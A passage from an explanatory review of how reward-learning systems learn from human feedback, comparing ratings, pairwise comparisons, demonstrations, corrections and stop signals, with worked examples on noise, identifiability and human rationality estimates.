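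Comparing helped most with distances, areas and piano notes, where people had to answer in units they rarely use. It helped least with taglines, the task of the seven that may be most like judging a robot's behaviour.

### The noise in each answer

Even if comparisons have fewer errors, scores might give more accurate estimates once the learner combines many answers, because each score can carry more information. Shah and colleagues therefore also worked out how accurately a learner can estimate the quality of d items from n answers in each format.

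Suppose each score is the item's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. If people spread n scores evenly over the d items, each item gets n/d scores, and averaging them gives an expected squared error of

d · σ² / n

For ten items, 100 scores and σ = 2, this is 0.4. For comparisons, the researchers assumed that noise affects the perceived difference between two items and that the person picks whichever seems better. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of Bradley–Terry. They proved that the best achievable error for comparisons is also proportional to d · σ² / n, where σ is now the noise in a comparison.

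Doubling the number of answers halves the error in either format, so collecting more data or adding more items does not favour one format over the other. Which format is better depends on the noise in each answer, and halving that noise reduces the error as much as collecting four times as many answers.

The theorem doesn't show how much less noisy comparisons have to be, because its upper and lower limits for their error differ by a factor of more than 400,000. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) extends the result to a wider family of models that includes Bradley–Terry, but the two formats still match only up to constant factors. The 2014 paper's advice is to collect a few answers in each format on items with known values, measure the noise, and then choose a format. This is hard to follow in reward learning, where the true values are usually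 unknown.

The choice of pairs matters too. If the items form two groups and only one pair links them, the error limit grows by an extra factor of d for comparisons but not for scores, because comparisons can relate the two groups only through that pair.

Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five randomly chosen people per format, without converting the scores, and repeated this 100 times. Comparisons gave a much lower squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and a somewhat lower one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). Scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358), but that difference is tiny compared with the variation between repetitions. Comparisons ranked the items better in all three tasks.

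### The same experts in both formats

Most of those tasks had correct answers, whereas reward learning is about what people like. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, studied judgements closer to taste. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three types of painting. They scored each painting from 1 to 5 on brushwork, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

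The experts agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them. On a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, comparisons reached 0.795 and ratings 0.697. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared them directly, but on only 28.7% when the researchers converted their ratings into comparisons of the same pairs. The advantage remained when both formats had the same number of judgements. It was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, which are probably the most subjective of the five criteria. The small difference for taglines may therefore not be typical of matters of taste.

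The experts always rated the paintings first, so they already knew them when they made comparisons. Agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy. But the experts clearly used the rating scale differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on teaching AI models to ask good research questions, more than 85% of the annotators' ratings on a five-point scale were 1 or 5. A scale used this way carries little more information than binary approval.

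Comparisons produced higher agreement but took about 108 hours of expert time, while ratings took about 7. Most of the difference came from the number of judgements, since there were 12 times as many pairs to compare as paintings to rate. Experts averaged about 42 seconds per pair and 34 seconds per painting. Fewer pairs might have been enough, because in a test with an AI judge the ranking settled well before the judge had compared as many pairs as the experts did.

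Each expert compared paintings of only one type, so the comparisons didn't show whether a good landscape was as good as a good figure painting. Zhao and colleagues used ratings on which the experts agreed closely to put the three rankings on a common scale.

### Learning from ratings alone

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, was an early system that learned from approval. A person watches the program act and gives positive or negative feedback on particular actions. The program learns to predict that feedback and generally takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. White and colleagues warn that choosing actions this way may not produce the best behaviour in tasks with continuous control, such as moving a robot's joints.

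Feedback of this kind is also hard to interpret because people reward and punish relative to what they expected. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan and colleagues found that people's feedback on an action depends on how the learner has been behaving. In the ordered-logit model, this means the cutpoint moves. Suppose a trajectory has a reward of 2 and β is 1. If the person expects a reward of 1, they approve 73% of the time. Once the learner has improved and they expect 3, they approve of the same trajectory only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes a fixed standard would conclude that the trajectory had got worse. Jeon and colleagues' model of praise avoids this mistake by including the person's expectation, but then the learner has to guess that expectation.

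White and colleagues extended the idea to whole clips and any number of grades. Their method rescales the predicted rewards to run from 0 to 1 and divides this range into one band per grade. It sets the edges of the bands so that the share of clips in each band matches the share that the person gave that grade. Someone who calls most clips good therefore gets a wide "good" band.

They compared this method with the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues in a study with 20 people. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order, to teach a simulated robot to run, swim or do a backflip. The clips lasted one or two seconds. In running, programs trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, and in swimming they did as well or better. Both formats taught the backflip, and the researchers thought the one learned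 from ratings looked better. The evidence for ratings is modest because each task had only six or seven people, with large differences between them.

Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. Comparisons were especially slow for the running robot, because many pairs looked nearly the same. But each comparison involves two clips, so participants judged more clips per minute when comparing. In the questionnaire, they described comparisons as more demanding and more discouraging, but liked the two formats equally.

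More grades do not always help. When one of the researchers taught the running robot using two to eight grades, it did better with three to seven than with two or eight. With simulated teachers, five or six grades worked well for a walking robot, but two or three worked better for a four-legged robot. The learner also treats clips with the same grade as equally good, which becomes a problem when a well-trained robot gets the top grade almost every time.

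In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) found that the method makes a grade most likely when the predicted reward lies near the middle of that grade's band, so training pushes all clips with the same grade towards the same value. As a result, the true reward function may not be among the method's best solutions, even when the person makes no mistakes.

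Their own method, R4, ranks clips instead of using bands. It repeatedly takes one clip of each grade, orders the clips by predicted reward, and penalises the squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If the grades contain no mistakes, the best solutions are exactly the reward functions that put every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. R4, one of the newest rating methods, therefore uses ratings only to put clips in order, which makes it something like a comparison method that takes less effort to collect comparisons for.

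With simulated teachers, R4 matched or beat three methods that learn from comparisons, as well as White and colleagues' method, in six simulated robot tasks. It learned significantly faster than all four in three of the tasks. Each method got the same number of answers, so the comparison methods had twice as many clips to learn from. But the simulated ratings lacked the shifts and quirks of human ones.

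Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 on eight people, who each gave 100 ratings in one or both of two tasks. Participants chose how many grades to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some used a grade only once, and they often gave different grades to clips with nearly the same score in the task. R4 still learned better behaviour than White and colleagues' method (p < 0.006). Participants rated their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. None of them gave comparisons, so the study can't show whether ratings or comparisons work better with real people.

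### Ratings and comparisons for language models

For language models, the learner is usually a reward model, a neural network that scores responses to a prompt. It can learn from ratings by regression or from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether people's ratings and comparisons agree. People rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses or called them equal.

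The ratings and comparisons matched for only 40.6% of 500 pairs. Most mismatches were mild, since in 45% of all pairs one format gave a tie and the other a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people. Even when everyone made comparisons, a fourth person's answers agreed with the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie.

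Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a language model. When people judged by comparison, the language model's win rate against a reference model rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people judged by rating, the ratings-trained reward model was slightly ahead, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3. A test can therefore favour whichever format it uses, a concern that also came up with the slider between two trajectories.

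Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) compared the two formats more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, using about 7,000 pairs of responses that people judged in both formats. Annotators rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of answer and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs with known winners.

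Regression on the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which ignores how strong each preference is, scored 91.5. A third version multiplied each answer's penalty by its strength m:

penalty = −m · log P

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This version scored 92.7, too close to 93.0 for the difference to mean much. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the learner uses all the information in the answer. They also found that ratings miss some small differences, since annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. But their annotators saw both responses while rating them, so these ratings were partly comparisons.

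Later work on the same data supports their conclusion. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared regression with a Bradley–Terry model trained only on which response was better, across many starting models. Regression performed much better overall, but its advantage was much smaller with the stronger starting models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the successor to Wang and colleagues' dataset, contains comparisons and uses the version of Bradley–Terry that weights each comparison by the strength of the preference.

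### The case for asking about strength

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that strength of preference is essential for language models. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better style on two others. B wins two prompts to one, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each style improvement 0.2, A is far better.

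They prove this with an example of two developers who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most, so that one prefers model A overall and the other prefers model B. The developers give identical comparisons, so any method that learns only from comparisons must choose the same model for both and be wrong for one of them.

The Bradley–Terry model infers strength of preference from how reliably people choose one response over another. Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone would reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, and also one with dangerous medical advice, so the model would treat fixing either flaw as an equally large improvement. Most datasets also contain only one answer per pair, which gives no indication of how reliable the choice was.

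The proof depends on people comparing responses to the same prompt. The problem is therefore less serious for robots, because people can weigh one consideration against another in a single pair of trajectories, such as distance from the laptop against distance from the user. It's much harder to write a natural question that compares a medical error on one prompt with a spelling mistake on another.

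Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They collected more than 25,000 such answers from five annotators, though nobody actually paid. The annotators reported that answering took about 6% to 10% longer than just choosing the better response. The amount measures a difference between two responses, so this method doesn't support the case for rating responses one at a time. Whitfill and Slocum reject ordinary five-point scales because a 5 isn't meaningfully five times as good as a 1.

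In their most direct test, people answered questions about three prompts and then said which of two complete models they preferred. Learning from the amounts people would pay identified the preferred model 90% of the time, against 83% for plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92% and 33%. When the researchers trained a chatbot on the full set of human answers, both methods favoured the preferred response about equally often. Weighting each case by the amount people would pay gave the new method a lead of 56.7% to 52.8%, though plain comparisons did better on matters of style. The new method is meant to make this trade-off, but the weighted test uses the same kind of answer the method was trained on.

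There may be easier ways to measure strength, such as the agreement between annotators that Kaufmann used. But agreement has the weakness Whitfill and Slocum describe, because people agree about obvious differences as well as important ones.

People seem to give useful answers about how strongly they prefer something, at least in broad categories. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart. They preferred the same response 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better".

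Ratings on a fine scale may look more precise than the opinions behind them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without holding a real opinion. In their analysis of existing data, removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

Comparisons can be unreliable too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' choices between two texts, and participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate experiment, Wu corrupted some of the comparisons used to train reward models. The models' accuracy on standard tests barely changed, even when the corruption had halved the strength of the reward signal.

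## What each format can pin down with few answers and with unlimited answers

Answers in some formats convey more than answers in others, even when the person never makes a mistake. Larian and colleagues compared formats by the size of the feasible set, which is the set of reward functions still consistent with every answer. They used a small grid world with two kinds of square, white and grey, so a reward function is two weights. The weight vector has length at most one, so all the candidates lie inside a disc, and the feasible set is a wedge of that disc.

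With five random queries per format, demonstrations left the smallest wedge, followed by comparisons, corrections and stop signals. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the smallest wedge, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stop signals. A simulated teacher answered all the queries without errors.

### How the order reverses

Suppose the coffee robot can take three routes from the same starting point. The true weights are 2 for distance from the laptop and 1 for distance from the user (only their ratio matters here).

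| Route | Distance from laptop | Distance from user | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 5 |

A demonstration of route A implies that A is at least as good as B and C. These two inequalities leave 32% of the disc, while a single comparison leaves half. But further demonstrations from this starting point only repeat route A, so the feasible set never falls below 32%. In a comparison, the person can also say that B is better than C, which means that the laptop matters at least as much as the user. Comparing all three pairs leaves 25%.

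Larian and colleagues' proof generalises this. A demonstration implies that the best trajectory is at least as good as every alternative from the same start. Direct comparisons could give the same inequalities, so any reward function that fits all the comparisons also fits all the demonstrations. Demonstrations never rank two inferior trajectories against each other, so a reward function can fit every demonstration but not every comparison. The feasible set for comparisons therefore lies inside the one for demonstrations. It is strictly smaller if at least one ranking of inferior trajectories doesn't already follow from the demonstrations, which Larian and colleagues assume.

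Corrections and stop signals are both special cases of comparisons. A correction compares two trajectories with the same starting point, and a stop signal compares a full run with one that stops partway through and stays still. Other comparisons can involve trajectories with different starting points.

The proofs show only that comparisons beat each of the other formats. The order of the other three comes from a single grid world. If people can correct any trajectory into any better one from the same start, they can correct C into B, so the same reasoning also puts corrections ahead of demonstrations. It can't rank demonstrations against stop signals, because each provides inequalities that the other doesn't.

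Comparisons may also need many answers to overtake demonstrations. Larian and colleagues varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random draws for each number. Demonstrations left the smallest feasible set on average at every number of queries. Comparisons came close at 15 to 20 queries but did not overtake them, even with only two weights to learn. Corrections and stop signals levelled off at much larger feasible sets because their later answers mostly repeated earlier ones.

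### How far real teachers are from the theorem

People make mistakes, which can change the ranking of formats. More answers average the mistakes out only if the learner models them correctly. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives an example in which people notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose three responses deserve rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the flaw in the worst is obvious next to the middle one but easy to miss next to the best. People might pick the best over the middle one 60% of the time, the best over the worst 60%, and the middle one over the worst 88%. The majority is right about every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited answers still ranks the middle response first, because of its large margin over the worst.

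Xing also analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' responses. No single reward function fit the strengths of the preferences, and the mismatch was larger than chance would explain.

The theorem also assumes that the reward is linear in a known list of features. If the list is incomplete, the true reward function is not in the disc, so a smaller feasible set is no better than a larger one.

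A real person also can't compare every pair of trajectories. With ten steps and five possible actions at each, there are nearly 10 million action sequences and about 48 trillion pairs. Most of those answers would be redundant, but it isn't clear in advance which ones.

Often the person can't choose from all the pairs. People who train language models usually compare responses to the same prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that the learner could then add the same amount to the rewards of all responses to a prompt without changing any answer, so the comparisons leave one unknown amount per prompt. This doesn't affect which response is best, but it removes the advantage that the proof gives comparisons over corrections, because that advantage depended on comparing trajectories with different starting points. Kaufmann describes a similar limit for whole subjects.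 If people compare poems only with other poems, a reward model can't learn from their answers how a poem compares with anything else.

For the feasible set from comparisons to lie inside the one from demonstrations, actions must also have predictable results, as they did in Larian and colleagues' experiments. Suppose a delivery can end well, passably or badly. Error-free comparisons of deliveries reveal only the order of these endings. But a person might demonstrate a route that always ends passably when another route is equally likely to end well or badly. This shows that a passable ending is worth at least the average of the other two. Comparisons between single deliveries can't show this, so their feasible set can include reward functions that the demonstration rules out.

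*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that even unlimited error-free comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour when chance is involved. Asking people to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed passable delivery against an even chance of a good or bad one, would solve this.

### When stop signals beat comparisons

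The theorem is about all possible queries, but a learner that asks at random gets a small and possibly poor sample of them. This is why stop signals worked better than comparisons in Larian and colleagues' lava world, where random pairs seldom differed in whether they touched lava. The true reward function there has weights of −8 for being on lava, −2 for being next to it, −1 for distance from the goal and −0.05 for each step. Many comparisons were therefore informative only about the less important weights.

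The result was different when the teacher chose the queries carefully. Across one set of 50 lava layouts, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations then left no regret, while stop signals left an average regret of 0.188. So whether comparisons or stop signals worked better in this world depended on how the queries were chosen. However, the teacher chose them using the true reward function, which no real learner has.

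### What stays hidden however many answers people give

Skalse and colleagues ask what each format would leave undetermined with infinite data, without assuming a linear reward. Three changes to a reward function are especially hard to detect: adding a constant to the reward for every step, multiplying all rewards by a positive number, and applying reward shaping.

A learner can't infer the scale of the rewards from error-free comparisons or demonstrations, because doubling every reward never changes which option is better. A noisy-rational person's error rate does depend on the size of the difference in reward, so the learner can infer the scale from mistakes if it already knows β. It needs β because the noisy-rational formula depends only on β times the reward, so doubling the rewards and halving β would leave the probability of every answer unchanged.

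Shaping changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · g(s′) − g(s)

Here g can assign any number to each state, and γ is a discount factor just below one, which makes later rewards count for less. Over a complete run, the amount the robot gains from g on entering a state is subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting state's term, −g(start), remains.

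For example, suppose there is no discounting and the delivery robot starts five steps from its destination and loses a point per step. Shaping could add a point for each step towards the destination and subtract one for each step away. The total for the direct route rises from −5 to 0, and the total for a route with one wrong step rises from −7 to −2. Both totals rise by five, so the direct route is still better by two points. Comparing complete runs from that starting point therefore cannot reveal the change.

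Short clips can reveal shaping. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away both earn −2 under the original reward function, but 0 and −4 after shaping. This assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward. If they judge it by regret instead, as Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose, clips don't reveal shaping either, because shaping doesn't change which decisions are best.

| Format, with unlimited answers | Constant added to every step | Shaping |
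|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Hidden | Hidden |
| Corrections and stop signals | Hidden | Hidden |
| Comparisons of complete runs, same start | Hidden | Hidden |
| Comparisons of complete runs, different starts | Hidden | Partly revealed |
| Comparisons of clips, equal length | Hidden | Revealed |
| Comparisons of clips, different lengths | Revealed | Revealed |
| Exact total reward of complete runs | Revealed | Partly revealed |

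The table assumes that tasks never end and that people judge clips by summed reward. Skalse and colleagues prove the results for demonstrations, complete runs, clips of any length and exact totals. The other rows follow from the same arithmetic, using Larian and colleagues' models of corrections and stop signals. Baur and colleagues' model of stop signals gives the same result because it depends only on how much worse each action is than the best one. The last row doesn't describe ordinary ratings, which can't be used to identify an added constant.

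These three changes are mostly harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that adding a constant to the reward or changing its scale doesn't alter the best behaviour in any environment, and compares scale to the choice between dollars and cents. Shaping doesn't alter the best behaviour either. The constant does matter, however, in tasks that can end early.

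Whether other kinds of ambiguity matter depends on what the reward function is for. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure the greatest loss that could result if any function in the feasible set could be the true one, then choose the behaviour that minimizes that loss. After a demonstration of route A in the coffee example, A is best under every remaining set of weights, so the ambiguity does no harm. But if something blocks route A, the robot has to choose between B and C. Weights of 1 and 2 also fit the demonstration, and a robot using them would take route C and lose two points of true reward.

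### What goes wrong in a new environment

A reward function learned from demonstrations can also depend on how the original environment worked. Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a shortcut that leads to a delivery half the time and a spill the other half. Adding ten points to the reward for delivering and subtracting ten from the reward for spilling leaves the shortcut's average reward unchanged, so an expert would behave the same way. On a drier floor, where only one run in ten ends in a spill, the altered reward function would overvalue the shortcut by eight points. Comparisons could reveal the alteration, because the person comparing runs sees whether the coffee spilled.

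Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem has no limit. If the new environment changes the probabilities of an action's results, a reward function that fits the demonstrations perfectly can give that action any average reward. The proof applies to reward functions that score an action's result as well as the action itself.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that when a reward function scores only states and actions, noisy demonstrations in one environment leave one number per state undetermined. With 100 states and five actions, there are 500 rewards to learn. The demonstrations reveal how often the expert takes each action in each state, but the frequencies in each state add up to one, so only 400 of them are independent.

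The free numbers are harmless until the environment changes. Suppose the delivery robot's destination is to its right, and it behaves perfectly after learning the shaped reward as 0 for pressing "right" and −2 for pressing "left". If someone then reverses the wiring of its wheels, the robot must press "left" five times to reach the destination, for a total reward of −10. Pressing "right" forever gives a total of 0, so the robot does that and never delivers anything.

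Demonstrations of the same task in two environments can determine the reward function except for a constant, if the environments differ enough. So can demonstrations in one environment by experts with different discount factors. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for whether two environments differ enough. With 100 states, a matrix built from both environments must have rank 199, one less than the maximum, because demonstrations never reveal the constant.

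### Ambiguity that no format removes

Larian and colleagues' theorem about single environments applies to every format they study. Suppose the coffee robot learns in a room where the user sits outside, so that every route is equally far from them. The weight on that distance is then multiplied by zero in every inequality, so the robot could set it to any value without contradicting an answer. In a second room, where the user sits at the table, a robot with the wrong weight could carry hot coffee past their elbow.

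The proof follows the same steps. It adds a large amount to the true weights in a direction in which trajectories in the first environment never differ, so no answer in that environment changes. But if trajectories in the second environment do differ in that direction, a large enough amount reverses one of the answers there.

Larian and colleagues show a milder form of the problem with two grid worlds. A robot taught only in the second layout may fail in the first, because the feasible set from the first lies inside the feasible set from the second. They worked out these sets from optimal demonstrations, so comparisons in the second layout might have removed some of the ambiguity. They also generated 200 layouts of six squares each. Some left only a thin wedge of possible weights, while others, typically those with more grey squares, left a much larger one.

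Amin and Singh illustrate the value of a second environment with a maze. An agent always takes the shortest path to a square x, and sometimes passes through a square y on the way. It may value only x, or also value y a little. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, then y must be worth something, and the distances indicate how much. In tests on 10-by-10 mazes with rewards from 0 to 10, even with the best of 100 single mazes, the estimated reward of at least one square was off by more than 5.

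If the experimenter could build any environment, the number of environments needed would grow only with the logarithm of the number of states. Amin and Singh's method for this case gives the agent a choice between staying in a given state and taking a gamble between the best and worst states, then varies the gamble to find the odds at which the agent switches.

Real experimenters have a limited set of environments and need to choose well among them. Larian and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Set Cover Optimal Teaching, starts from a list of every inequality that any query in any training environment could produce. It repeatedly picks the environment that covers the most remaining inequalities, until none are left. It then picks queries within the chosen environments in the same way.

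They tested the method on an ordinary grid world and the lava world, holding back some layouts of each, and ran the experiment ten times. On the held-back layouts, the method left no regret in the ordinary grid world and almost none in the lava world, whichever format the teacher used. The same number of random queries left more regret in every case. But the formats needed different numbers of environments to cover the list, which in the lava world averaged 5.5 with demonstrations, 7.5 with comparisons and 12 with stop signals.

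These results show how well a teacher could do if it already knew the true reward function. Villin and colleagues' learner has to choose environments without that knowledge, using only demonstrations by simulated experts. After 100 demonstrations, its largest loss across 1,000 new environments was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when it cycled through ten, and 0.14 when it chose the most informative of the ten after an initial round of cycling.

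In a separate test, a version of the learner often picked mazes where the expert couldn't reach any goal. These were useful because the expert's aimless wandering showed that all the squares it could reach were equally rewarding. But further demonstrations in the same set of environments can't eliminate the loss in other environments. Villin and colleagues prove that part of this loss may come from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal, and only adding a different environment can reduce that part.

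## How human error and effort change which format is best

The results on feasible sets assume a teacher who never errs or tires. A format that is very informative in principle can still be a poor choice because real people make mistakes answering it or find it exhausting.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) studies errors in people's answers. Earlier work usually gave every format the same rationality coefficient β, often 1. But steering something under time pressure is harder than watching two finished runs and picking one, so the right β may be much lower for demonstrations than for comparisons.

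### Estimating β for each format

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues give the person a known reward function and ask them to answer as though it were their own. The learner then knows the reward of every possible answer, which leaves β as the only unknown. It picks the β that makes the person's answers most probable, which means maximising

Σ [β · r(c) − log Σ exp(β · r(c′))]

The outer sum runs over the person's answers c, and the inner sum over every answer c′ they could have given to the same query.

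Suppose someone compares ten pairs of trajectories, where the two in each pair differ by one unit of reward, and picks the better one eight times. The estimate of β is log(8/2), or about 1.4. If they get all ten right, the estimate is infinite, because the data contain no errors. Someone who is right 80% of the time will get all ten right about 11% of the time, so a short calibration can badly overestimate β.

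Ghosal and colleagues first tested the idea on simulated teachers in a grid of 100 squares with a goal in one corner. Each square had one of four colours, and the reward function gave each colour a value. The teachers provided demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals. For a stop signal, the teacher saw the whole planned route and chose the best moment to end it, so the choice set contained every possible stopping time. The learner calibrated β on five answers for each of four known reward functions, then received five answers about an unknown one. Its estimates of β were off by only about 0.05 on average.

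When the teachers made many mistakes, the learner with a fitted β had much lower regret than one that assumed β = 1. This held for all three formats, and the fitted learner did about as well as one given the true β. When teachers were more reliable than β = 1 implies, assuming β = 1 did little harm.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Suppose a coffee robot is choosing between two equally likely reward functions and asks the user five comparison questions. In each pair, one trajectory is better by one unit under the first reward function, and the other is better by one unit under the second. The true β is 1, so the user answers correctly 73% of the time. About one time in eight, most of the five answers will be wrong.

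If three answers are wrong and two are right, a robot that assumes β = 1 assigns 73% probability to the wrong reward function, while a robot that assumes β = 5 assigns it more than 99%. If the user never errs, the robot that assumes β = 1 still assigns more than 99% probability to the right reward function after five answers. Here, underestimating β slows learning, while overestimating it lets a few mistakes make the robot nearly certain of the wrong reward function.

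Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. When a person gives a worse answer than they could have, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes a high β will therefore favor a different reward function, under which the mistake is a good choice.

They recommend erring toward a low β when no good estimate is available. In the simulations, underestimating β left regret about as low as using the correct value did, but the learned weights were further from the true ones. This is a drawback for anyone who wants to interpret the weights or use them in another environment.

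### Why comparisons can overtake demonstrations

A low β also changes how much information each format provides. Suppose a reward function has two weights, each either 1 or −1, and the four possible reward functions are equally probable, which makes two bits of uncertainty. The robot can behave in sixteen ways. Four of the behaviours have the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The other twelve have the features (0, 0), so their reward is zero whatever the weights are. For a demonstration, the person picks one of the sixteen behaviours. For a comparison, the robot shows the behaviours with features (1, 1) and (−1, 1) and asks which is better.

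If the true weights are (1, 1), the behaviour (1, 1) earns 2, the behaviour (−1, −1) earns −2, and the other fourteen earn 0. The person therefore demonstrates the best behaviour with probability

P(best) = exp(2β) / (exp(2β) + exp(−2β) + 14)

With β = 1, this is 7.39 / 21.52, or 34%. In 56% of demonstrations the person picks one of the twelve neutral behaviours. These are equally probable under all four reward functions, so the learner gains no information from them.

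In the other 44%, the person picks one of the four informative behaviours. The probabilities of the four reward functions then become 77.6%, 10.5%, 10.5% and 1.4%, leaving 1.05 bits of uncertainty, a gain of 0.95 bits. The expected gain from a demonstration is 0.44 × 0.95, or 0.42 bits.

The two behaviours in the comparison differ only in the first feature, so one is better by two units. With β = 1, the person picks the better one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. The learner starts with one bit of uncertainty about the answer, and 0.53 bits of that come from randomness in the person's choice, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. The table gives the expected gain for other values of β.

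| β | Chance that a demonstration is informative | Bits gained if it is | Expected bits, demonstration | Expected bits, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 44% | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 97% | 1.95 | 1.89 | 0.98 |

An informative demonstration gives exactly twice as much information as the comparison, because it provides the same evidence about both weights instead of one. The demonstration is therefore the better query only if the person picks an informative behaviour more than half the time, which happens when β is above about 1.15. Below that, the comparison is better because it doesn't let the person choose a neutral behaviour.

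The same β can also give very different success rates in different formats. At β = 1, the person picks the better option in 88% of comparisons but demonstrates the best behaviour only 34% of the time, because there are so many ways to get a demonstration wrong.

The example depends on counting the twelve neutral behaviours separately. If the learner treated them as one option, demonstrations would be informative at least 80% of the time and would be the best format at every β. Real tasks have enormous numbers of mediocre trajectories, so the effect is plausible outside toy problems. However, the value of β at which the ranking reverses depends partly on how the designer defines the choice set.

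Ghosal and colleagues found the same reversal in their grid world. When simulated teachers had the same β for every format, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration when β was low, and demonstrations were more informative when β was high. They also built a toy problem like the one above, in which comparisons lose their advantage if the reward function has many separate aspects. The learner has to guess which aspect to ask about, and the person is indifferent between the two options whenever the learner guesses wrong.

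### When the learner picks the format

A learner that can ask for any format uses β twice, once to choose what to ask and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated the effects of these uses by giving simulated learners the correct β for one, both or neither.

In one test, the teacher's β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals, while the default learner assumed 1 for all three. Using the correct values to select queries made a large difference because the learner then asked for comparisons. Using them to interpret the answers mattered less because the default only underestimated the comparisons' reliability.

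In a second test, the true β values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stop signals, and the default was 10. The default learner mostly asked for demonstrations, which were the most reliable format, but it treated them as far more reliable than they were. Here, using the right β to interpret answers mattered more.

Erring toward a uniformly low β protects the learner from trusting mistakes, but the learner still can't tell when a particular person gives good comparisons and bad demonstrations.

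Ghosal and colleagues then ran a study with seven people. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. In the demonstrations, participants used the arrow keys to steer a dot across the grid at six steps a second, and the dot kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. In the comparisons, they had unlimited time, and the screen showed how long each trajectory had spent on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's responses for the other four.

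Using the fitted values instead of assuming β = 1 reduced regret when the learner used only demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no clear difference when it used only comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was largest when the learner chose between the two formats (p = 0.0001). The averages cover 35 trials by the same seven people, so the evidence is weaker than the smallest p-value suggests. The researchers also made demonstrations difficult on purpose. The study is good evidence that β can differ between formats and that the difference is worth measuring, but it doesn't show that people generally compare better than they demonstrate.

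### Time, mental load and preference

Comparisons are not always the easy format. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 72 people teach Lunar Lander in four formats. Participants landed the craft themselves with the keyboard, gave a video a thumbs up or down, chose the better of two videos, and marked the best part of a video with a slider. Each person answered five questions in each format, and the researchers balanced the order across participants.

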